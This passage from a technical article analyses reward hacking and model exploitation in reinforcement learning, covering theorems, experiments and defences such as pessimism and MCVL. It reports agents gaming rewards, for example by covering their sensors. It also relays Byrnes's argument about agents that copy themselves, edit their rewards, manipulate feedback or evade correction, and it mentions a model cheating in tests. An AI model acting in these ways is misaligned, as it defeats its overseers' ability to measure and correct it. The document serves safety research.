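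The *gradient* of a return is the direction in which small changes to the probabilities raise the return fastest. If the gradients for the model and for reality point in different directions, some small step raises one return and lowers the other, as it does here. Avoiding such steps requires the two gradients to point the same way at every policy where neither is zero. The paper proves that the two rankings are then identical.

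That last part is the hardest to prove. Skalse and colleagues could use the fact that a return is linear in the rewards, since raising the reward in one state by 1 raises the return by the discounted number of visits to that state. The return is not linear in the model, because changing a transition probability also changes how often the agent reaches later states. The newer proof instead uses the fact that a return is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's probabilities. For such functions, a relation between the two gradients that holds in a small region also holds across the whole space of policies.

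The theorem requires finite numbers of states and actions, a discount factor below 1, and that the agent can reach every state. It also applies to the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best return, and to the set of nearly deterministic policies, so inversions can occur among policies that a sensible algorithm might produce. On the landing, a policy that takes the stairs 97 per cent of the time and otherwise parks earns 8.73 in the model and 6.11 in reality. A policy that takes the stairs 90 per cent of the time and otherwise takes the lift earns 8.6 in the model and 6.17 in reality. The model's returns therefore put the two policies in the wrong order, though their real returns differ by only 0.06.

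The paper's title is slightly stronger than the theorem, because an imperfect model that ranks every policy correctly is not exploitable. The model in the table would rank every mixture of the stairs and the lift correctly if those were the robot's only options and the landing were the only place where it had a choice. With more options and more states, it would be quite a coincidence for an imperfect model to rank every policy correctly.

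Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies helps with faulty rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any such list and any intended reward, there is an unhackable coded reward that ranks the policies differently but still distinguishes some of them. The 2026 paper shows that the proof needs one more condition, which rules out lists whose policies differ in only one respect. The paper also gives a counterexample showing that the same conditions do not guarantee a corresponding result for models.

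The counterexample has two states and three policies. One policy earns the full reward in both states, another earns nothing in either, and the third earns it in only one. Every possible model ranks these policies in the same order, so no model is exploitable, and the counterexample is less worrying than it sounds. The guarantee fails only because it requires two models that rank the policies differently. It remains an open question whether there is a simple condition under which finite lists of policies allow such a pair of models.

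### From a faulty model to a faulty reward, but not back

The 2026 paper also proves that every exploitable pair of models yields a hackable pair of rewards. Take the version of the stairs example in which the robot falls six times in ten. The learned model favours the stairs and reality favours the lift. Now leave the model aside and, in the real building, create a second reward that pays for each combination of state and action according to how much more often the stairs policy visits it than the lift policy does:

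$$R'(s,a)=F^{\text{stairs}}(s,a)-F^{\text{lift}}(s,a)$$

*F* is the discounted number of visits. Under this reward, the stairs policy scores higher than the lift policy by the sum of the squared differences in visits, which is always positive. The lift policy scores higher under the original reward, so the two rewards are hackable.

This link is neat but weak, because the construction uses the learned model only to pick out the two policies. One could construct such a reward for any two policies with different real returns, so the result doesn't mean that a bad reward causes model exploitation, or that repairing the reward would prevent it.

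The converse fails. Suppose one reward is 1 whenever the agent takes a first action and 0 otherwise, and the other is 1 whenever it takes a second action and 0 otherwise, regardless of the state. One policy always takes the first action and another always takes the second. With γ = 0.9, the policies have values 10 and 0 under the first reward, and 0 and 10 under the second, so the rewards are hackable. But a wrong model of the transitions can't change these values, since neither the rewards nor the policies depend on the state, so no model is exploitable on this pair of policies.

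The counterexample depends on policies that ignore the state. If the agent could also use a policy that takes the first action only in the kitchen, that policy's return would depend on how often the agent was there, and a wrong model could predict that frequency incorrectly. The example still shows that gaming can occur where there is no model error to exploit.

### The safe horizon

Requiring exact agreement is too strict, so the 2026 paper also considers a tolerance ε. A model is *ε-exploitable* if, for some pair of policies, one is better by more than ε in the model and the other is better by more than ε in reality. With ε = 0.1, an inversion of 0.06, like the one on the landing, would not count.

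Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the model's worst error in total variation distance over all combinations of state and action. The *effective horizon* 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that matter, which is 10 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 for 0.99. The paper proves that the model is not ε-exploitable on any set of policies if the effective horizon is at most

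$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

The proof starts from the tightest form of the simulation lemma. With an effective horizon of *h*, the error in any policy's return is at most

$$B=h-\frac{h}{1+(h-1)\,\delta}$$

If the estimated values favor one policy by more than ε and the true values favor the other by more than ε, the errors for the two policies must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of them must exceed ε. That is impossible if *B* is no greater than ε. Setting *B* equal to ε and solving for *h* gives the *safe horizon* *H*.

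With ε at 1, the tolerance equals the most that the agent can earn in one step, and the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√δ:

| Worst error δ | Safe horizon | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 0.76 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 0.91 |
| 0.001 | 32.6 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 0.99 |

A model whose probabilities are never off by more than 1 per cent is therefore safe for an effective horizon of 11. A horizon of 100 requires an error of at most about 0.01 per cent, so planning ten times as far ahead requires a model about a hundred times as accurate.

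Part of this severity comes from keeping the tolerance fixed at one point, which is 9 per cent of the highest possible return at a horizon of 11 but only 1 per cent at a horizon of 100. If the designers instead accept inversions of up to 10 per cent of the highest return, the permitted error is about 0.012 at a horizon of 10 and 0.0011 at a horizon of 100, so it shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the horizon rather than to its square.

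The bound can't be improved without further assumptions, as a small example from the proof shows. Suppose the delivery robot earns 1 for every step on which it is still running, and can drive in either of two lanes. One lane is safe, while the other carries a 1 per cent chance at each step of breaking down for good. The learned model swaps the lanes, so its worst error is only 0.01, but the robot picks the risky lane. With γ at 0.99, the safe lane is worth 100 and the risky one about 50. With an effective horizon of 11, they are worth 11 and 10, so the robot loses exactly the tolerated 1 point.

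In general, a policy that is best in the model can fall short of the truly best policy by more than the tolerance ε. The model may overestimate the first policy's value by up to *B* and underestimate the second's by as much, so the loss within the safe horizon can reach 2ε but no more.

The formula is of little use as a guarantee for offline learning, because δ is the model's largest error over all states and actions, including actions missing from the data. If the model predicts that the robot will descend the stairs safely and the real robot always falls, δ is 1 and the safe horizon is 2, however accurate the model is in the rest of the building. The theorem also covers only finite state spaces. Total variation distance works poorly for continuous ones, because when movement is deterministic, a predicted position that is a millimetre off counts as completely wrong.

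Real tasks may also be much easier than the worst case. Ni and colleagues obtained good policies from rollouts of several hundred steps, although nobody could show that their learned models met such a standard. The safe horizon explains why long tasks are difficult, but it doesn't predict when a particular model will fail.

### Whether training finds the inversion

All these theorems concern whether some pair of policies is ranked in the wrong order, not what an algorithm will do. On the landing with three options, such pairs exist, but training in the learned model should still end with the robot always taking the stairs, which is also the best policy in reality.

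Skalse and colleagues also call their own definition arguably too strict. Under it, a pair of rewards is hackable even if the only inversions involve complicated behaviour with a low coded reward and a high intended one. Training on the coded reward is unlikely to find such behaviour. In their example, an agent probably won't solve climate change while learning to wash dishes.

A faulty reward can do damage even when the policy that maximizes it is the intended one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses policy-gradient training, which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely in small steps. If the faulty reward for a bad output is above the policy's current average reward but below the reward for the best output, the policy can stall near the bad output before it improves further.

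Nor does a small error in the reward guarantee a small loss. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes, presents an example with three states in which a slight error leads to the worst possible policy. In terms of the delivery robot, it runs as follows:

- The robot waits in the depot for about 1,000 steps until it gets a parcel, and earns nothing meanwhile.
- Each step with a parcel costs 1 point.
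- A delivery earns 100 points, after which the robot returns to the depot.

Delivering each parcel at once earns 99 points every 1,002 steps, or about 0.1 per step. Suppose the designers change the reward for holding a parcel from −1 to 5, reasoning that a robot with a parcel is about to do something valuable. Delivering at once still earns about 0.1 per step, but keeping the same parcel forever earns 5 per step, so the robot never delivers it. Its intended reward is then −1 per step, the lowest average that any policy can get.

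The designers' mistake was to treat part of a state's value as reward. Van Roy's theorem, from work with Marklund and Infanger, shows that mixing any fixed share of value into the reward, however small, has this effect if deliveries are rewarding enough and parcels rare enough. People who compare short clips of behaviour can easily introduce the same error, because they tend to favour clips that seem headed for success. Van Roy mentions a policy for the video game Montezuma's Revenge that learned from such comparisons and got stuck at the top of a ladder on the way to a key.

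### An agent that covers its sensor

A cleaning robot shows how these faults interact with pessimism. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites a well-known 2016 example in which a robot that earns reward for seeing no mess closes its cameras. Suppose that cleaning earns 1 point per step in both coded and intended reward, while covering the dirt sensor earns 1.2 points per step in coded reward and 0 in intended reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, repeating either action forever is worth ten times its reward per step.

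| Situation | Value of cleaning | Value of covering | What the agent does | Intended return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, no penalty | 10 | 12 | Covers the sensor | 0 |
| Penalty of 0.5 per step on the unrecorded action | 10 | 7 | Cleans | 10 |
| Covering is well represented in the data | 10 | 12 | Covers the sensor | 0 |
| Model wrongly predicts 0.8 points for covering | 10 | 8 | Cleans | 10 |
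| Accurate model, corrected reward | 10 | 0 | Cleans | 10 |

In the first row, the values and the model are both correct. The agent covers the sensor because that is the better policy under the coded reward.

In the second row, nobody in the log has covered the sensor, so a method like MOPO subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. Covering the sensor then earns 0.7 points per step, and the agent cleans instead. This works only because the penalty is larger than the 0.2 points per step that covering gains over cleaning. If covering earned 2 points per step, its penalised value would be 15, and the agent would cover the sensor. The penalty can also rule out real improvements. If a new brushing movement earned 1.4 points per step under both rewards, the same penalty would lower its value from 14 to 9, and the agent would keep its old routine.

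In the third row, this protection is gone. If earlier robots covered their sensors often enough, the model can predict the result with confidence, so the penalty vanishes and covering the sensors scores best. A log collected by a policy that had already learned to game the reward would be particularly dangerous. Adding more data of this kind worsens the behaviour even though it makes the model more accurate.

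In the fourth row, the model happens to underestimate the reward from covering, so a model error hides the reward error. Better data would correct the model and take the agent back to the first row. Improving the world model can therefore lower the intended return.

Only the repairs in the last row remove the cause. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of reward hacking that need different repairs, though it notes that they overlap. Designers should change what they reward if the reward is flawed, and change the environment if it lets the agent bypass the task. Here they could measure the dirt on the floor in some other way, or mount the sensor where the robot can't reach it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) makes the first kind of repair, using people's preferences to correct a reward that the designers wrote. None of these repairs requires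 a better prediction of what the robot will do next.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward gaming in practice requires limiting either the available policies or the amount of optimisation, unless designers give up optimising rewards. Pessimism limits the policies to those the logged data covers, but that data may include behaviour that games the reward.

### Experience corrects values but reinforces a faulty reward

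The obvious alternative to pessimism is to let the agent collect new experience. This corrects wrong value estimates, but it makes the agent's behaviour worse if the reward is wrong.

Suppose the same cleaning robot learns by Q-learning with a step size of 0.5, and the correct value of cleaning is 10. In the first case, the reward is right, so covering the sensor earns 0, but the robot overestimates the value of covering it at 12. Each time the robot covers the sensor, this estimate falls, first to 11.4, then to 10.8, 10.3 and 9.8. After the fourth try the estimate is below 10, so the robot goes back to cleaning.

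Now suppose that covering the sensor earns the coded 1.2 points, and that the robot underestimates its value at 3. The robot cleans, as its designers want, except when it occasionally tries covering the sensor at random. Each try raises the estimate, to 6.6, 8.4, 9.3, 9.75, 9.98 and then 10.09. After six tries the robot prefers to cover the sensor, and further experience moves the estimate towards 12. The update rule reduced the value error in both cases, but in the second case only that error had kept the robot cleaning.

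Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, bases an argument about future AI on this difference. He responds to "Welcome to the Era of Experience", a book chapter in which David Silver and Richard Sutton expect powerful agents to learn mainly from their own experience. For agents with a critic, Byrnes distinguishes specification gaming from *goal misgeneralisation*, where the learned value function departs from the reward in unfamiliar situations. The agent uses the value function to judge a plan before carrying it out, and the reward corrects the value function only afterwards.

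For some plans, correcting the value estimate after the first attempt is too late. Byrnes's examples are an agent that copies itself to another computer and one that edits its own reward function. The delivery robot's fall down the stairs is a more ordinary example if it breaks the robot. Byrnes also points out that people who avoid addictive drugs act on a value judgement that their reward system would overturn if they tried the drug. Like the underestimate of 3 in the second example, that judgement persists because they never test it.

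Silver and Sutton's original proposal partly answers this objection by suggesting a reward that combines measurements from the world, such as a user's heart rate or exam results, and adjusts the combination according to the user's feedback. If the agent starts to cause distress, the feedback should change the reward. Byrnes replies that a capable agent could game the feedback too, by pressuring or manipulating the person who gives it. In *Foom & Doom 2*, a later 2025 essay, he adds that reward functions are written in code, not natural language, so the agent optimises what the code computes rather than what its programmers meant. A success detector like those in the previous section learns its rule from labelled images, but he thinks such learned components change how the agent games the reward without preventing it.

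Sutton replied on X, and other readers raised objections below the essay. One reader argued that human feedback would fix the simple examples, and that the more likely danger is a value function that has learned some odd substitute for what people want. Byrnes responded that such errors usually correct themselves in an agent that never stops learning, because trying the plan gives it the reward signal it was missing. He made exceptions for irreversible actions and for situations that the agent deliberately avoids. The reader countered that a reward can correct only what it measures, and that it may not cover unfamiliar moral questions or plans too complicated for people to judge. Byrnes agreed that nobody could rely on a reward function to evaluate behaviour all the way to superintelligence.

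Another reader suggested developers may have to solve specification gaming anyway to build very capable systems. Byrnes expected the usual cycle of testing an agent and adjusting its training to keep working for language models, and he thought companies would soon correct the dishonesty of early 2025 models. The cheating of GPT-5.6 Sol in METR's 2026 tests suggests this was too optimistic. His larger worry is that the cycle will fail once an agent can foresee that its developers would correct it and can plan to avoid being corrected.

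The mechanism in Byrnes's argument is sound, as the two Q-learning examples show. His further prediction, that such agents would by default be callously indifferent to people, doesn't follow from the mechanism alone, and the essay offers no experiment to support it. He is also writing about agents that learn continually. For an offline agent, his two exceptions are the normal case, because any error it makes in judging an unrecorded action persists until someone deploys the agent. The new trials in WoVR and World-VLA-Loop let the agent correct such errors, but they would also confirm any mistake the success detector makes on real images.

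## Experiments in which the reward itself is wrong

In the example of the cleaning robot that covers its sensor, a penalty on unfamiliar actions kept a faulty reward from doing harm, provided that no robot in the log had done so. Experiments partly support this. Pessimistic agents can do well even with a useless reward, but only if the data steer them towards good behaviour. Pessimism can also leave a correct reward with little influence.

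### Training on useless rewards

For *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, researchers trained about 16,000 offline agents, most of them on datasets whose reward labels they had replaced with one of the following:

- zero for every transition;
- a random number between 0 and 1 for each transition;
- the true reward with its sign reversed.

The experiments used D4RL's three walking robots and 15 tasks from Meta-World, in which a robot arm does things like opening doors and pushing objects. The five algorithms were CQL, ATAC, PSPI, IQL and the decision transformer, none of which learns a world model. ATAC and PSPI train the policy against critics that are about as pessimistic as the data allow. IQL has no explicit pessimism, and the decision transformer predicts the next action from the history and a desired return.

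The table gives normalised scores under the true reward for policies that ATAC trained, with plain imitation of the data for comparison.

| Dataset | Imitation | ATAC, true reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
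| Walker2d medium-replay | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

The most surprising result is on Hopper's medium data. The true reward gives the robot a point for each step it stays upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. With the sign reversed, the best plan is to fall over as soon as possible. Yet the robot trained on the negated reward stayed up for 998 of 1,000 steps on average, compared with 541 for imitation and 808 for ATAC with the true reward.

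### Why staying within the data can be enough

The paper argues that pessimism gives the agent a "survival instinct", an incentive to stay within the data in the long run. Suppose the delivery robot's log shows a reward of −1 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying within the logged behaviour forever is worth −10. ATAC and PSPI allow values as low as twice that, so they can assign −20 to an action outside the data. The robot then keeps to familiar behaviour even though it receives −1 at every step.

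Formally, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem:

$$\max_\pi\;J_{\text{coded}}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\leq 0$$

Here *c* is 1 for any pair of state and action that the data don't contain and 0 for all others, so the constraint forbids the policy from ever using a pair outside the data. Copying the recorded actions one at a time doesn't achieve this, because if an operator stopped some of the recorded episodes early, an action from one of them may lead to a state for which the data contain no next action.

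Staying within the data helps with the task only if the data have what the paper calls a *positive bias*. Hopper's data have this bias because an episode ends when the robot falls, so longer episodes tend to be better. On the medium data, the score is almost proportional to episode length. An agent that tries to stay within the data indefinitely therefore ends up hopping properly.

The main theorem assumes that the data cover the best policy. If every near-solution of the constrained problem falls at most ε short of the best intended return, the learned policy falls short by at most ε plus a term that shrinks with more data and more pessimism. The assumption about ε already contains much of this conclusion. The more substantial result is the proof that pessimistic algorithms solve the constrained problem at all, which covers MOPO and MOReL as well as several model-free methods. For MOPO and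 MOReL, the proof, like their original guarantees, requires reliably knowing where the model is uncertain, and an ensemble of networks may not provide this. The researchers leave experiments with model-based methods to future work.

### Hints in the data and the tuning

For Hopper and Walker2d, the researchers helped the agents with wrong rewards by removing the transitions in which the robot falls, because an agent could otherwise stay within the data by falling. This is reasonable given the theory, but it means that someone who knew the goal had taken the worst outcome out of the data.

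Removing the falls from the data also affects the comparison with the true reward. On Hopper's random data, ATAC scored 5.6 with the true reward and 22.6 with a reward of zero, but only the zero-reward data had the falls removed. When the researchers removed them from the true-reward data as well, the score rose to 18.8, so the removal accounted for most of the difference.

In contrast, CQL's score on Walker2d's medium-replay data dropped from 74.1 with the true reward to 0.5 with zero rewards. The wrong reward may not explain this drop, because CQL scored only 0.4 even with the true reward once the falls were gone. The researchers suspect that its training becomes unstable without end-of-episode signals. These runs therefore provide little evidence about how well CQL's form of pessimism, which COMBO borrows, works with a wrong reward.

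In Meta-World, an episode normally lasts 500 steps whether or not the arm succeeds, so the data generally has no positive bias. The researchers changed the tasks so that success ends the episode and counts as staying at the goal forever, while a failed attempt runs until the time limit. This again distinguishes the successful episodes without using the reward.

The researchers also used the true reward to choose settings. For each dataset and each kind of reward, they tried up to four settings, most of which affect the degree of pessimism, and kept the one with the best true score. They then trained ten new agents with that setting, which avoids reporting a lucky run. However, someone who had only a wrong reward could not have chosen the setting this way.

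### When the reward matters, and when it should

All the recorded episodes for HalfCheetah last 1,000 steps, so survival doesn't distinguish good running from bad. Its medium-expert dataset mixes data from a fast runner and a mediocre one. With the true reward, ATAC scored 91.5, close to the expert's level. With the negated reward it scored 41.0, almost exactly the average of 40.7 in the medium dataset. Both ways of running were in the data, so pessimism didn't rule out either, and ATAC learned the worse one because the negated reward favored it. Imitation, which ignores rewards, scored 67.9, better than ATAC with the negated reward.

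The replay datasets for Hopper and Walker2d, which record many stages of an agent's training, lie in between. With a wrong reward, ATAC still beats imitation on them but scores well below what it achieves with the true reward. Varied data therefore let the agent learn a better policy from a correct reward, but also contain more behaviours that a wrong reward could lead it to choose.

Narrow data have the opposite problem. If the log shows only one way to keep going, the agent will behave in roughly the same way whatever the reward. Averaged over the 15 Meta-World tasks, ATAC succeeded 73 per cent of the time with the true reward and between 71 and 73 per cent with the wrong ones. Imitation reached 71 per cent, so the true reward contributed almost nothing. The decision transformer is also insensitive to the reward, even though it uses no pessimism. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, it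 scored 78.8 with the true reward and 78.3 with its negation, so it gained almost nothing from the true reward, though the wrong one did little harm.

A designer who finds that the delivery robot has been scanning parcels repeatedly may want to correct the reward and retrain on the same log. But if the log contains little except repeated scanning, a strongly pessimistic agent will continue to scan. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* similarly warns that new reward labels may not easily remove social biases in data. It also recommends that researchers train on wrong rewards as a control, because a high benchmark score may be due more to the data than to an algorithm's ability to maximise return.

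Removing bad behaviour from the log is a more promising use of the effect. On 16 datasets from a safety benchmark, the researchers deleted every transition that had incurred a safety cost and trained ATAC on the rest, with no other changes. The resulting policies stayed within the cost limit on 9 datasets, compared with 7 for the best specialised method for each dataset, which used all the data and had access to the costs. On the four circle tasks, however, ATAC's costs were 2.8 to 6 times the limit. The same filtering might work against specification gaming if someone can recognise the gaming in the log and enough good behaviour remains after its removal.

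### Screening new experience

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) addresses agents that discover a loophole while learning. Its method, MCVL, is for ordinary trial-and-error learning and checks each surprising transition before the agent may learn from it.

One of their test environments, Box Moving, has an agent that should push a box upwards. A cell at the bottom gives a bonus of 5 points, but collecting it over and over moves the box down. The agent first trains in a version without the bonus, where it learns a reward model and Q-values. When it later presses the cell for the first time, the procedure runs as follows:

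1. The reward model doesn't predict the bonus. The gap between the predicted and the observed reward exceeds a threshold, which triggers a check.
2. The algorithm makes two copies of the agent and trains each for 500 updates. One learns only from the stored experience, and the other also gets the new transition in every batch.
3. The first copy continues to push the box up. The second learns to collect the bonus.
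4. Both copies act for 30 steps from the same 20 starting states, and the old reward model and Q-function, which stay frozen during the check, score what they do.
5. If the second copy scores lower, the algorithm discards the transition and resets the environment. Otherwise it stores the transition for further training.

Like the target in model-based value expansion, the score is a discounted sum of predicted rewards, here 30 of them, and a final Q-value. Suppose the reward model predicts 0.5 per step for pushing the box up and −0.5 for pushing it down, and the final Q-value is 10 in both cases. With this task's discount factor of 0.95, the first copy scores 10 and the second −5.7, so the algorithm rejects the transition. The bonus itself doesn't count toward the score, because the frozen reward model was not trained on it.

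In a control version, the bonus is on the top cell, and collecting it doesn't interfere with the task. MCVL then accepts the transitions with the bonus and learns the best policy. A simpler rule that discards every transition with a surprising reward doesn't learn the best policy, because it also discards useful discoveries.

The check needs the long forecast. When Opryshko and colleagues instead compared the policy before and after a single update, the check didn't reliably prevent gaming, because one update hardly changes the behaviour. By the time the behaviour does change, the Q-function and the reward model already give higher scores to exploiting the loophole.

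### Results on seven tasks

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL in four small grid worlds and three modified robot tasks.

| Task | Loophole | Data for the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | A bonus for an action that moves the box the wrong way | Version without the bonus |
| Absent Supervisor | A forbidden short cut costs points only when a supervisor is present | Supervisor always present |
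| Tomato Watering | A bucket makes every tomato look watered | Version without the bucket |
| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch makes rocks earn 10 points instead of costing 1 | Version without the switch |
| Reacher | Holding the arm in one small region for 15 steps earns 50 points | Random actions |
| Ant | Hard contact with the ground at high speed triggers a faulty sensor | Random actions |
| HalfCheetah | Running fast with the front of the body low triggers a faulty sensor | Random actions |

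The standard algorithms, double DQN for the grid worlds and TD3 for the robots, exploited the loopholes. On all seven tasks, MCVL's final performance was comparable to that of an *oracle*, the same algorithm trained on the intended reward. Its average on HalfCheetah was slightly lower than the oracle's, but within the margin of error over ten runs. In three of the grid worlds, it reached strong performance sooner than the oracle.

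The checks slow training on the robot tasks. Training took 1.8 times as long as with plain TD3 on Reacher, 3 times as long on Ant and 4.2 times as long on HalfCheetah, where it rose from about 65 minutes to four and a half hours.

In a further experiment, Opryshko and colleagues removed the check, let the agent learn from every transition, and replaced the observed rewards with predictions from a reward model that they froze after the first stage. This much simpler method matched the oracle on five of the seven tasks, so most of the protection came from a reward model trained without any examples of the loophole. The check made a clear difference in Absent Supervisor, where nine of the ten runs without it did worse than the worst oracle run. In one run on Ant, the policy exploited errors in the frozen reward model, and its predicted return rose far above any achievable return while its real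 performance collapsed.

They also tested the usual defence, a penalty of adjustable strength that keeps the policy close to a trusted one. For each grid world, they checked whether the penalised objective would, at any strength, rank the oracle's policy above both the trusted policy and the one that exploits the loophole. They derived policies from Q-values in two ways and used two measures of distance. In 9 of the 16 resulting combinations, no strength worked for any of the ten runs. A penalty strong enough to exclude the loophole also excluded the improvement, as with the cleaning robot. This test compared finished policies and didn't train new ones under the penalty, so it shows a limit of the objective rather than the results of a tuned algorithm.

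### A return estimate as the anchor

MCVL compares simulated futures, as a world-model method might, but its decision depends on the learned reward model and Q-function. The transition model only supplies the states for them to score, and in most of the experiments it was the true environment. Opryshko and colleagues used a learned transition model only in Box Moving, where a model trained on 50 episodes of random actions was good enough for MCVL to match the oracle. Both copies act in the same model, so it only has to preserve their ranking.

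Tomato Watering is an exception. The bucket changes what the agent sees, so a model that predicted the agent's observations would predict a field of watered tomatoes, and the reward model would assign a high reward. The researchers therefore supplied a transition model that tracks the real state of the tomatoes, and MCVL avoids the loophole only with this model. A world model can thus help against a corrupted sensor if it represents the state that the sensor misreports, but here the researchers provided that knowledge.

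The theoretical guarantee also depends on the return estimate. If the estimate is within ε of the intended return for both copies, MCVL rejects any transition that would lower the intended return by more than 2ε and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. With the grid-world settings, a reward model off by 0.1 at every step can shift the return estimate by about 1.6, even if the Q-function is perfect. The guarantee then covers only losses greater than about 3.1. Nobody can measure ε directly, because the agent lacks the intended reward.

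The first-stage data must therefore be free of gaming. Without such data, MCVL did no better than the standard algorithm in Box Moving, but 300 training steps in the safe version were enough for all ten runs. Random actions were enough for the robot tasks because their loopholes require high speed or a still arm, which random movement rarely produces. But in CoastRunners, the boat would collect bonus points from the start. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that their check wouldn't reject the circling if the reward model had already learned to value those points.

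The check is also weaker in unfamiliar situations. It detected gaming less consistently when the number of supervisors on the screen was raised from one to ten, a purely visual change. In principle, MCVL could also screen a fixed log if somebody first selected a clean part of it, but the experiments don't test this.

### Where the idea comes from

The principle of judging a change by one's present goals is older than these experiments. An agent that can alter its own reward function might do so because it predicts far more reward afterwards. If it instead scores the predicted behaviour by its present reward function, the change looks bad. Opryshko and colleagues cite several earlier versions of this idea, including Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the new version is better by its current objective.

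Tom Everitt and several co-authors developed the theory from 2016 onwards, around the time of his doctoral thesis at the Australian National University, *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence* (Everitt, 2019). Everitt and Hutter's technical report *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (2018) distinguishes two ways an agent can predict the results of a policy. Self-corruption aware predictions allow for the possibility that the agent's own actions will later modify the policy, while self-corruption unaware predictions assume that the policy will stay fixed. MCVL forecasts how learning would modify the policy, but scores the modified policy with the estimates from before the change.

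### Pessimism about a learned reward

Language models offer a simpler setting for testing pessimism against a faulty reward. In *best-of-N* selection, a model writes *N* answers to a question, a learned reward model scores them, and the program returns the highest-scoring answer. This involves only one decision, with no later states and no bootstrapping. But choosing the highest of many imperfect scores favours overrated answers, just as choosing the highest Q-value favours overrated actions. A larger *N* can therefore make the selected answers worse.

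Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract a penalty for unusual answers:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=\hat r(x,y)-\lambda\,\lVert P(x,y)-T(x,y)\rVert^2$$

*T* is the reward model's internal representation of question *x* and answer *y*, and *P* is a second network that learns to reproduce *T* on typical answers. *P*'s error tends to be larger on answers unlike those it was trained on. The formula resembles MOPO's, but the uncertainty is about the reward model rather than the next state.

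They trained *P* on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested the method on GSM8K, the harder MATH-500, and BigBench-Hard, which covers other kinds of reasoning. The intended reward was whether the answer was correct. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the program chose from 512 answers.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
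| Reward model | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty clearly helps, but the paper's headline gain of 15.5 per cent is overstated because it compares the method's best result at any *N* with the plain reward model's result at 512. With *N* at 512 for both, the gain on GSM8K is 9.6 points, or about 13 per cent. Even with the penalty, accuracy declines from its peak on all three sets, by 1.5, 2.3 and 7.5 points.

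On the two unfamiliar sets, the program did best when it ignored the reward model and picked the most typical answer. As with the agents that did well with a reward of zero, familiarity with good data was a better guide than a bad reward. Picking the most typical answer also has the same weakness, because a correct but unusual answer would be passed over. In one example from GSM8K, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer that lacked the required final line near the top of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. Some of the improvement may therefore come from favouring the usual format.

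A more accurate network *P* did not detect unusual answers better. The larger versions reproduced the reward model's representation with about half the error of the small ones, but the answers selected with them were correct 78 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 81 to 82 per cent for the small versions. Yu and colleagues suggest that the larger networks also learned to reproduce the representation of unusual answers, so the error no longer distinguished those answers from ordinary ones.

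### The missing test

The most direct test of learned world models would be to train a method such as MOPO or COMBO on a log in which some of the behaviour exploits a loophole in the coded reward, then score the resulting policy by the intended reward. Such an experiment is hard to find, although one may exist. The agents in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* learned offline but without a world model, and their rewards were meaningless or reversed, not plausible with a loophole. MCVL was tested on rewards with real loopholes, but it learned by trial and error rather than from a log. The policies trained in video simulators could earn reward from false success signals, but those experiments didn't deliberately include such exploits in the training data.

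The lack of such tests may reflect how researchers think about the problem. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* sorts existing remedies into those that correct the reward, those that restrict the policy while it optimises a fixed faulty reward, and those that involve people. It has no separate category for better prediction of the environment.

The experiment would be informative only if it varied the share of gaming in the log, because how well pessimism protected the cleaning robot depended on that share. When ATAC was trained with the negated reward on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, it copied the worse of the two policies that had generated the data. This suggests that a pessimistic method would learn to game the reward once the log contained enough gaming.
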